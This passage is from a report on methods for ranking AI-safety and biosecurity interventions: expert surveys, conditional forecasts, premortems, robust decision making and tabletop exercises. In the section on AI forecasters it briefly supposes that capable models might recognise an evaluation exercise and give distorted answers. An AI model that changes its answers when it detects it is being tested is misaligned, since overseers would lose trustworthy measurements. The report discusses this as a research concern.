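A pilot for the same survey ranked the measures differently. In June 2024, 15 people attending a conference on AI safety rated how effective 37 measures would be over the next five years. They put red lines first, followed by having a significant fraction of a company's staff work on safety. Incident reporting was not in their top five, and the staffing measure did not make Uuk and colleagues' final list of eight priorities. Fifteen people are too few to overturn the main survey, but risk assessment before release, outside audits and whistleblower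 protections did well in both. No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority of the 15.

### Putting a price on the question

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about technical research instead of rules for companies, and included a sum of money. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105 on two five-point scales:

- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
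- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The highest score, 21.25, went to predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and scheming came third with 20.19. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn came last.

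The $10 million budget changed the ranking considerably. Controlling access to a model and securing its interfaces tied for third on importance, with 4.75 out of 5, but scored only 2.75 on tractability and fell to 44th overall. Protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware also scored much better on importance than on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for such security work, because $10 million may be too little. The ranking is therefore not a good reason for a funder with $200 million to avoid security.

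Each expert could say that $10 million would be well spent on every area, so naming a price does not make them choose between areas. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area both important and tractable. Fifteen areas averaged at least 4 out of 5 on both scales, and giving $10 million to each would cost $150 million.

The score is also hard to interpret as value for money. An expert who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" on importance raises an area's score by a quarter, but may mean that the area matters slightly more or ten times more. The top score for importance came from three people, too few for small differences in rank to mean much.

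The ranking also leaves out 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues dropped because they had too few ratings. These included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, along with tests of AI's ability to automate AI research. Their absence doesn't mean that experts thought them unpromising.

### Full rankings

Two other exercises had participants rank options. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to map disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Twenty-nine European officials, academics, think-tank staff and industry representatives gave their views on AI policy in two rounds between April and June 2024.

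On five-point scales, these experts rated many outcomes as more desirable than probable. New ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizens' panels, scored 4.14 for desirability but 2.82 for probability. Strong global governance by 2030 scored 4.38 for desirability and 2.91 for probability. Ranking by desirability alone would put both near the top, but a ranking that also included the chance of adoption might not.

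Citizen participation then came last when the experts had to rank five priorities, with an average rank of 3.14, while transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first with 2.81. If everyone had ranked at random, every option would have averaged about 3, so the group had almost no collective order of preference. Some experts complained that the ranking questions were difficult and that they considered many options equal, in which case they could not rank those options meaningfully. Ojanen and colleagues dropped such questions from the second round.

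Civil society groups produced a clearer order in February 2025, after the international AI summit in Paris. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking exercise by Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. They narrowed the proposals from a 61-person workshop to ten, which 44 organisations then ranked. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on.

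| Priority | Average points |
|---|---|
| Legally binding red lines | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protections | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
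| Regular AI summits | 3.16 |

The gap between first and last is wide enough for an official to reasonably conclude that these groups would give up another summit to get binding red lines. An agreement scale would not have revealed this trade-off.

But a ranking of broad proposals may not show which specific measures respondents support. The proposal on audits covered bias, transparency and accountability, checks on whether companies had kept their safety promises, and penalties for those that had not. An organisation that cared about only one of these had to vote for all of them. The red lines did not specify which systems to ban, so their supporters may want quite different laws. Jeanmaire and colleagues also treat a high average as a sign of consensus, but an item could score 7.25 because nearly everyone placed it third or fourth, or because most placed it first and a large minority placed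 it last.

### Risks with and without mitigations

The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covered 272 experts from 37 countries, is the largest and most recent of these studies. It is also the most likely to mislead readers looking for safeguards, because it ranks risks but includes a scenario in which people take action. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

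For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

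| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. These estimates come from AI specialists without a record of accurate forecasting.

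The description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined compulsory audits and another a treaty. As a result, nobody can attribute the fall from 21.5% to 12% to any particular measure. The fall also doesn't reliably show which risks are easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues note that the highest risks may have fallen furthest because they are easier to tackle, because work on them had already begun, or just because they started higher.

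They say they did not ask "which of the many possible mitigations will actually work", how easily anyone could reduce each risk, or what the mitigations would cost. They suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable mitigations are. Anyone who uses the existing study to choose safeguards is mistakenly treating a ranking of risks as a ranking of interventions.

The study shows how a question's format affects the ranking. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, which is practically a tie. When every expert had to name just three main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks led with 27%, and overreliance on AI rose from 20th place to eighth. The two questions also differed in scope, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose their three concerns from the whole list.

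### Assuming that everything goes well

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies implemented it properly and a capable regulator oversaw it. This separates a measure's value from the politics of getting it adopted, which is useful because experts on bioweapons may know little about legislatures. The answers are a reasonable first step if readers then adjust for the chance that each measure would pass and work as intended.

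Leaving out that second step can make a large difference. The invented incident-reporting law had a 1.7% chance of preventing the harm. Uuk and colleagues' instruction in effect means assuming that every step but the last will succeed. The law's chance of preventing the harm then equals the chance that the regulator's action works, 30%, which is about 18 times higher.

Some measures are much harder to carry out than others, so they may lose different proportions of their apparent value in practice, which could change the ranking. A company can protect whistleblowers by changing its contracts and policies, while outside audits need trained auditors and agreed methods. Several of Uuk and colleagues' respondents said the lack of standard methods was a problem for audits, and some feared audits could be biased. Audits might therefore lose more of their value than whistleblower protections would.

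Uuk and colleagues' respondents had to assume competent enforcement, which the European experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues would probably have questioned. Asked what would keep EU rules effective as AI changes, the European experts ranked enough resources for enforcement first, with 67% calling it very important. But they rated a powerful, well-resourced European AI Office, the body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as only slightly more likely than not.

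### Who answered, and who did not

None of these studies drew a random sample of experts, and most of the people invited did not take part.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Main imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 92 | 51 | At least 11 worked at one company, Google DeepMind |
| Uuk and colleagues | 303 | 76 | Few from industry |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 | Many invitees had written the research under assessment |
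| Saeri and colleagues | 826, plus open recruitment | 272 | 79% from Europe or North America |
| Ojanen and colleagues | 203 | 29 | Three from industry |
| Jeanmaire and colleagues | Open distribution | 44 organisations | Civil society, think tanks and academic bodies only |

About 12% of the industry experts invited to take Uuk and colleagues' survey completed it, compared with 27% of academics and 29% of people at non-profits. Another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical problems that company staff would have noticed, and that the people who responded may worry more about AI than those who didn't.

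In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that staff of AI companies agreed with the 50 practices more strongly (1.54 on average) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This suggests that including more industry respondents would not have reduced support for safeguards. It does not necessarily mean that companies welcome constraints. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and these people may disagree with colleagues in sales. *New Survey*, a summary of the results, lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, including several from Google DeepMind who are known for safety research. Companies also already followed some of the practices, which made those practices easier for their staff to endorse.

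Conflicts of interest are clearest in the survey of research areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who were lead authors on important papers in each area, and asked whether another $10 million would help that area. These researchers know the most about the problems, but they might also receive the money. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether researchers favoured their own work. The organisers have interests too. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and an Australian bank paid for Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, though they say the bank did not influence the results.

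The surveys are also less independent than they look. Three of the respondents Uuk and colleagues name also appear on Schuett and colleagues' list, and at least eight are co-authors of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, many of whom served on its panel. O'Brien and Ojanen, who led surveys of their own, answered Uuk and colleagues' questions. Uuk and colleagues also took many of their measures from the 50 practices surveyed in 2023. Agreement among several surveys in favour of outside audits therefore partly reflects the same community answering similar questions.

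### Questions that force a choice

Survey designers have other ways to make experts choose, none of which these six studies used. Each has its own weakness.

One survey method gives each expert a fixed budget of, say, £20 million and a list of what every measure costs, and the expert decides how to spend it. Funding one measure then means giving up another, as it does for a real funder. However, the method needs credible cost estimates, and an expert who wants money for a favourite field can put the whole budget there.

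In **paired comparisons**, the expert sees two measures at a time and picks the more effective one. A statistical model then turns the choices into a ranking. Each question is easy, but 27 measures make 351 pairs, so each expert can compare only a fraction of them.

In **best-worst scaling**, an expert sees four measures at a time and picks the most and least effective. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between the measures. Showing each of 27 measures four times would take 27 screens, compared with the 108 ratings that Uuk and colleagues requested. Experts never have to order the middle of a long list, which should suit those who find full rankings difficult, as Ojanen and colleagues' panel did. The method can still force a choice between measures that an expert considers equal.

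All three would distinguish between measures that everybody likes, but they would not fully solve the problem of comparing staff training with licensing. If six of the ten experts believed in licensing, it would beat training by six votes to four in a paired comparison. If only four did, it would lose by six votes to four, even though its average estimated effect would be 4%, four times that of training. Choices show which measure each expert prefers but not by how much, so researchers also have to ask the experts to estimate the size of each measure's effect.

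## Can expert forecasts measure how much an intervention reduces risk?

Experts can estimate how much an intervention reduces risk by forecasting the risk with and without it and taking the difference. If an expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 2% without a safeguard and 1.5% with it, the estimated reduction is half a percentage point, or a quarter of the risk.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, applied this method to nuclear war. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A month later, nearly all of them estimated how much six policies would reduce that risk, and how likely governments were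 to adopt each one with and without $500 million spent to get it adopted.

The two clear favourite policies were a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states and a "failsafe review", in which each of those states looks for ways it might use a weapon by accident. The last column of the table is approximate because it multiplies the medians.

| Group and policy | Cut in risk if adopted | Chance of adoption, without and with $500m | Risk removed by the $500m |
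|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 0.125 points |
| Experts: failsafe reviews | 20% | 15%, 30% | 0.15 points |
| Superforecasters: network | 15% | 10%, 18% | 0.012 points |
| Superforecasters: failsafe reviews | 10% | 7%, 10% | 0.003 points |

The experts and the superforecasters both thought the network would reduce the risk more than failsafe reviews would, if governments adopted the policies. But the experts thought money would do more to get the reviews adopted, so on their figures a funder should choose the reviews. On the superforecasters' figures, the network is four times better. Asking people only whether each policy was effective would have missed this disagreement.

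The participants also forecast the effect of all six policies together, which allows for overlap between them. The median expert thought the package would halve the risk. If the two favourites worked independently, they would together cut it by 40%, so the other four would add fairly little.

### Cause and correlation

A forecast of the risk "if the law passes" can mislead, because a law's passage is also evidence about the world. Suppose a government is considering a law to make screening of DNA orders compulsory, which would halve the risk of an engineered epidemic. Nobody yet knows whether terrorists are seriously trying to cause one. If they are, the government will probably find out and pass the law.

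| Are terrorists trying? | Chance | Chance the law passes | Annual risk without the law | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 80% | 2% | 1% |
| No | 80% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When the law passes, terrorists are trying two times out of three, so the average risk is 0.7%. When it fails, they are trying about one time in 19, and the average risk is 0.3%. A forecaster who answered the question perfectly would therefore give a higher risk with the law than without it, even though the law halves the risk whether or not terrorists are trying.

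In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight describes bets made in 2022 on a site that used points instead of money. The implied chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year was 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. The bettors may have thought that a no-fly zone would cause a launch, or that leaders willing to declare one would also take other aggressive steps, in which case the declaration itself might add little danger.

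The same problem affects forecasts about slowing AI down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. A law to slow AI might reduce the risk by less than these eight percentage points. Progress might be slow because the technology had reached its limits, which would make later decades safer too, whereas a law that held back a technology still capable of rapid progress might only postpone the danger.

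Researchers can reduce the problem by rewording the question. They can ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether the law passed, so that forecasters can't infer anything about terrorists or politicians from its passing. They can also fix the circumstances, by asking for the risk with and without the law in a world where terrorists are known to be trying to cause an epidemic. Dynomight warns that this second remedy works only if the question fixes every circumstance that affects both the law and the risk. If the question asks about a law passed this year and an epidemic two years later, the epidemic can't have caused the law, but a terrorist threat could still have caused both.

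The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random and have people forecast the results. A regulator phasing in outside audits could randomly choose which AI companies are audited first, and forecasters could predict the difference in serious incidents between the two groups. This would work for common incidents, but not for catastrophes that may never happen.

### AI and engineered epidemics

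The study most relevant to AI safeguards is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Of the experts, 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

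The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The institute then described 13 capabilities that AI might gain and asked the experts for a new forecast for each. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

To value the safeguards, the institute used a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It asked about two kinds of safeguard:

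- **Model safeguards:** the developers of the most advanced models have to keep the model files private, and they add protection against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- **DNA screening:** major economies require companies that make DNA and similar molecules to check their customers and orders.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumptions about AI | 0.3% |
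| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

Together, the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the risk in that scenario and about 90% of the increase due to AI. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that saves 850 lives a year on average. The institute also tested a milder scenario in which AI enabled 10% of non-experts to make the virus, and the two safeguards again brought the risk close to its starting level.

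These results are easy to misquote. The safeguards' effect should be measured from 1.25%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, mentions a rise to 1.5% and then a fall to 0.4%, but the 1.5% belongs to the scenario about the virology test, so subtracting one from the other wrongly credits the safeguards with 1.1 points. The whole reduction also can't be credited to better filters and DNA screening, because the model safeguards include a ban on releasing the files of the most advanced models, a far more controversial measure than protection against jailbreaking.

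A government that can adopt only one safeguard needs forecasts of the risk with each safeguard alone, as well as with both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk would be 0.9% with model safeguards alone and 0.6% with screening alone. Screening would then remove 0.65 points on its own, but 0.5 points if model safeguards were already in place. Model safeguards would remove 0.35 points on their own, but only 0.2 points after screening. The institute's forecasts assume adoption, so a funder would also need to know the chance of adoption, which the nuclear study included.

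Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar figures by splitting the risk into six estimates, from how many people have the relevant training to how many would die. In this model, AI that coached attackers in both laboratory work and planning would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti used data from a forecasting survey and the institute helped run the review. The estimates are also very uncertain, with Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure running from 0.15% to about 13%.

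### A forecast with a known answer

Nobody can yet check a forecast of epidemics in 2028, but a laboratory trial has tested a related forecast. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters expected. The last column is the difference between the two medians.

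| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Implied gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The actual difference was not statistically significant, so the trial found no clear benefit from AI. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but the panels were small, and the superforecasters' lead over the specialists could be chance. That lead was mostly in predicting how novices would do without AI. The superforecasters were only slightly closer than the virologists on the gain from AI, which corresponds to an intervention's effect.

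The trial also casts doubt on the virology test as a warning sign. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team on that test by April 2025, though most of the experts had expected this only after 2030. Their conditional forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 would then be about 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed the 77 forecasters, their median was 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is imperfect because the panels were different, but people may change their minds less than their conditional forecasts imply.

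A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After 65 of them saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell to 0.2%. This lower estimate applies to mid-2025 models. The forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

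### Experts against superforecasters

The two groups disagreed even more in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by an engineered pathogen, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 1% among biological risk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters, though only seven of those experts completed the final survey.

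Few people changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed slow written exchanges and large teams of mostly anonymous users. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the original reasoning.

Track records have not settled whether experts or superforecasters are right about long-term risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by then. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Individuals in both groups also did no better than a simple forecast of no change. Accuracy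 on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk.

These disagreements need not affect a ranking of safeguards against the same threat, because the size of the risk cancels out, as it does in the cost-effectiveness formula. The nuclear experts and superforecasters differed fivefold on the chance of catastrophe but gave similar estimates, 50% and 42%, of how much all six policies would reduce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that two risk models can give different estimates of expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order.

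### Two ways to improve a panel

The IDEA protocol, which researchers at the University of Melbourne developed partly for biosecurity, gives each panel a fixed procedure:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
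3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second answer, with no pressure to agree.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging them.

For instance, the discussion might reveal that one expert assumed DNA screening would cover every supplier, while another assumed it would cover only large ones. The last step, taking the median, has good support from the tournament, where the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

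Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to give more weight to experts who perform better. Experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows, giving a range for each. They score well on calibration if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they said it would, and well on information if their ranges are narrow. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts with very poor calibration.

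In this invented example, three experts estimate how much DNA screening would reduce a risk, after giving 90% ranges for ten test questions:

| Expert | Truth inside the range | Calibration × information | Weight | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | Calibration too poor | 0% | 60% |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 75% | 30% |
| C | 8 of 10 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 25% | 10% |

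A plain average of the three estimates is 33%, while the weighted average is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. Expert A's narrow ranges sounded authoritative but were usually wrong. (Cooke's full method combines the experts' whole ranges, not just their best guesses.)

Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions helps only to the extent that those questions test the relevant knowledge. Predicting benchmark scores may require different knowledge from predicting how a safeguard will affect terrorists, and the tournament gives little reason to assume that skill carries over. Parry and colleagues tried a simple form of selection by performance, looking only at the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel, which is a modest difference beside the 200-fold gap between individual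 answers.

### Scarce experts and AI forecasters

Careful forecasts take a lot of time. The median participant in the nuclear study spent nine hours on it, and the experts spent more than 1,300 hours in total, partly on questions about the risk itself. Even at a tenth of that effort per policy, forecasting the effects of all 831 mitigations in the MIT database would take about 18,000 expert hours.

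The experts are also hard to find. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists on AI risk modelling, report that few people have deep knowledge of a field such as biological weapons, and fewer still also understand AI. Eliciting estimates requires an experienced facilitator, and experts struggle to give informed answers without some initial data. Superforecasters could partly make up for the shortage, but workshop participants doubted whether they could judge highly technical questions, such as how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack.

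AI models are another possible substitute. They can answer far more questions at far lower cost, and Jackson and colleagues cite research in which the models' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known results. But models that agree with experts may also share their errors. A model trained on what virologists write, for example, might repeat their mistaken expectation that novices would succeed 30% of the time.

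Jackson and colleagues also describe problems specific to AI forecasters. Different models give inconsistent answers, and they are biased towards situations that are common in their training data, where unprecedented catastrophes are rare. Using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is also circular, and more capable models might recognise such an exercise and give distorted answers. Policymakers may distrust even accurate forecasts.

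Jackson and colleagues favour combining AI estimates with human oversight. AI models could screen a long list of interventions, and human experts could then forecast the effects of the most promising ones. The experts should also assess a random sample of the interventions the models rejected. If they would have kept five out of 20, the screening isn't useful because it discards too many good interventions.

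## How do red-team exercises and stress tests expose weak interventions?

Experts forecast that two safeguards would cut the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, assuming that governments adopted them and companies complied. Red teams and stress testers drop assumptions like these to see what fails. They don't need to agree on how large the risk is, and often they don't need to estimate anything.

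Red-team exercises and stress tests use four main techniques. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. In assumption-based planning, analysts look for the assumptions that must hold for a plan to work. In a tabletop exercise, officials act out an invented crisis. In robust decision making, analysts use a computer model to test options against many possible futures.

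### Explaining a failure before it happens

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting with five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the impolitic ones.
4. Each person reads out one reason in turn until the list is complete.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

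In one of Klein's examples, a team was planning software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

A premortem on the invented incident-reporting law might begin with "The law has been in force for two years, and the same fault has just shut down a second hospital." One participant might answer that the regulator's best analysts had left to work for AI companies. Another might say that the hospital was running a freely downloadable model, so no company was responsible for installing the fix, a problem the earlier theory of change did not include.

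The evidence for premortems is thin. Klein cites a 1989 experiment to say that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the researchers counted the reasons and did not judge their quality. Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, which is useful only if they had been overconfident.

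A 2016 experiment comes closer to testing whether premortems find real problems. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Judges found more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that the real project had missed. None of these experiments tested whether a premortem improved a real government policy.

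### Assumptions a plan cannot do without

Assumption-based planning, which researchers at the American policy institute RAND developed for the US Army, is more systematic. It starts with the written assumptions behind a theory of change:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that the plan would need major changes if they were false, and vulnerable, meaning that they could become false during the plan's life.
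3. For each, choose a signpost, an observable sign that it is starting to fail.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The reporting law depends on the assumption that a company can fix a faulty model wherever people are using it. This assumption becomes more vulnerable as downloadable models improve. A signpost would be the share of serious incidents that involve such models. As a shaping action, officials could encourage hospitals to buy only from suppliers that promise to install fixes. As a hedge, they could pay for hospitals to keep paper records ready. This analysis produces a short list of things to watch and prepare, and sometimes a reason to drop the plan because nobody can afford the hedge.

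Analysts can do similar work using only documents. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) used 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and applied 15 scenarios to each university. The scenarios involved increasingly capable AI, to find the point at which the written rules no longer led to an accountable response. Under the scoring rules, strength in one part of the response could not make up for a gap in another, which is sensible because an excellent appeals procedure is no use if nobody has the authority to make the original decision. Poudyal presents the method as a diagnostic, not a ranking, and it tests only what the documents say, which may differ from what staff would do.

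### Testing options across many futures

Robust decision making is for cases in which people cannot agree on a forecast. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes it as stress-testing strategies across hundreds of plausible futures to find which actions hold up in many of them. The usual steps are:

1. Agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties.
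2. Run every option through a model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the uncertain values each time.
3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Redesign the options to cope with those conditions, and run them again.

RAND researchers applied the method to a water agency's long-term plan in southern California. They found that the plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported supplies. The agency could watch for that combination without first settling how likely it was.

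An invented example with three interventions and three futures shows the choice that remains after the modelling. Higher scores mean more harm prevented.

| Intervention | Few companies control the best models | Capable models are free to download | AI progress slows | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: licences for AI developers | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4.3 | 6 |
| B: stronger defences for hospitals and utilities | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.7 | 7 |
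| C: a national AI emergency team | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. If capable models become free to download, A scores 0 and B scores 6, so an official who chose A has a regret of 6. B's largest regret is 7, in the future where a few companies stay in control. C is never the best option, but its regret never exceeds 4.

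With equal weights, A has the highest average. Choosing by average is reasonable when officials can defend the weights and make enough such decisions for good and bad luck to roughly cancel out. Minimising the largest regret is more reasonable when nobody can defend the weights and the decision is large and hard to reverse. It may also help a coalition whose members expect different futures, because none of them has to accept an option that would be terrible in the future they expect.

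The ranking depends on how the futures are weighted. If the other two futures split the remaining weight equally, A has the highest average when the downloadable-model future gets less than about 38% of the weight, C does between about 38% and 43%, and B does above that.

Minimising regret ignores probability, so a very unlikely future can decide the result. The choice can also change when someone adds an option that the rule would not pick. Suppose intervention D scores 0, 12 and 0. D's largest regret is 9, so the rule would not choose it, but adding it raises C's largest regret to 8. B's stays at 7, so B replaces C as the choice. Officials who use the rule should therefore remove unrealistic options first.

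In a European example that used no computer model, seven staff members of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, scored more than 40 policy options for *AI Preparedness* (2026). They judged how each would perform in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development, and kept the 20 that did well across them. These include AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

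This cut the list in half but left the order of the rest uncertain. The staff rated all 20 options either "urgent" or "very urgent". The summary and the conclusion each list six very urgent options, but only four appear on both lists. CFG also required options to be valuable in several futures, which rules out those that insure against only one. An option that scored 30 in the takeoff and 0 in the other four futures would fail this test, even though its average of 6 would beat that of an option that scored 5 in all of them.

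### Four invented epidemics

Tabletop exercises test whether people can carry out a plan, which a model of the future cannot do. The designers write a scenario and give each player a role, such as health secretary. A facilitator describes the crisis, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator then makes the situation worse. Observers record what the players ask for and cannot get, and the organisers write this up in an after-action report.

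Biosecurity has used these exercises for decades. The Johns Hopkins biosecurity centre helped run Dark Winter and later ran Clade X. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, ran the 2021 exercise with the Munich Security Conference.

| Exercise | Scenario | Players | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Terrorists release smallpox in three American states | Mostly former senior officials, with Oklahoma's governor as himself | Too little vaccine, overwhelmed hospitals, disputes between federal and state leaders |
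| Clade X, 2018 | Extremists release an engineered virus that kills about 150 million people | Former and serving American officials | No way to make a new vaccine within months, weak public health system |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | A new flu from China kills 586,000 Americans | Federal agencies, 12 states, hospitals and companies | Unclear leadership, too little money, shortages of masks and ventilators |
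| NTI exercise, 2021 | Terrorists release an engineered monkeypox virus that kills about 270 million people | Senior leaders and experts from four continents | Slow international warnings, weak oversight of risky research, too little money for preparation |

Dark Winter's finding on vaccines led to the clearest action. In the scenario, the United States had only about 12 million usable doses. Within months of the exercise, the US government began buying enough vaccine for the whole population. But the September 11 attacks and a series of anthrax letters had happened in between, so the exercise was not the only reason for the purchase.

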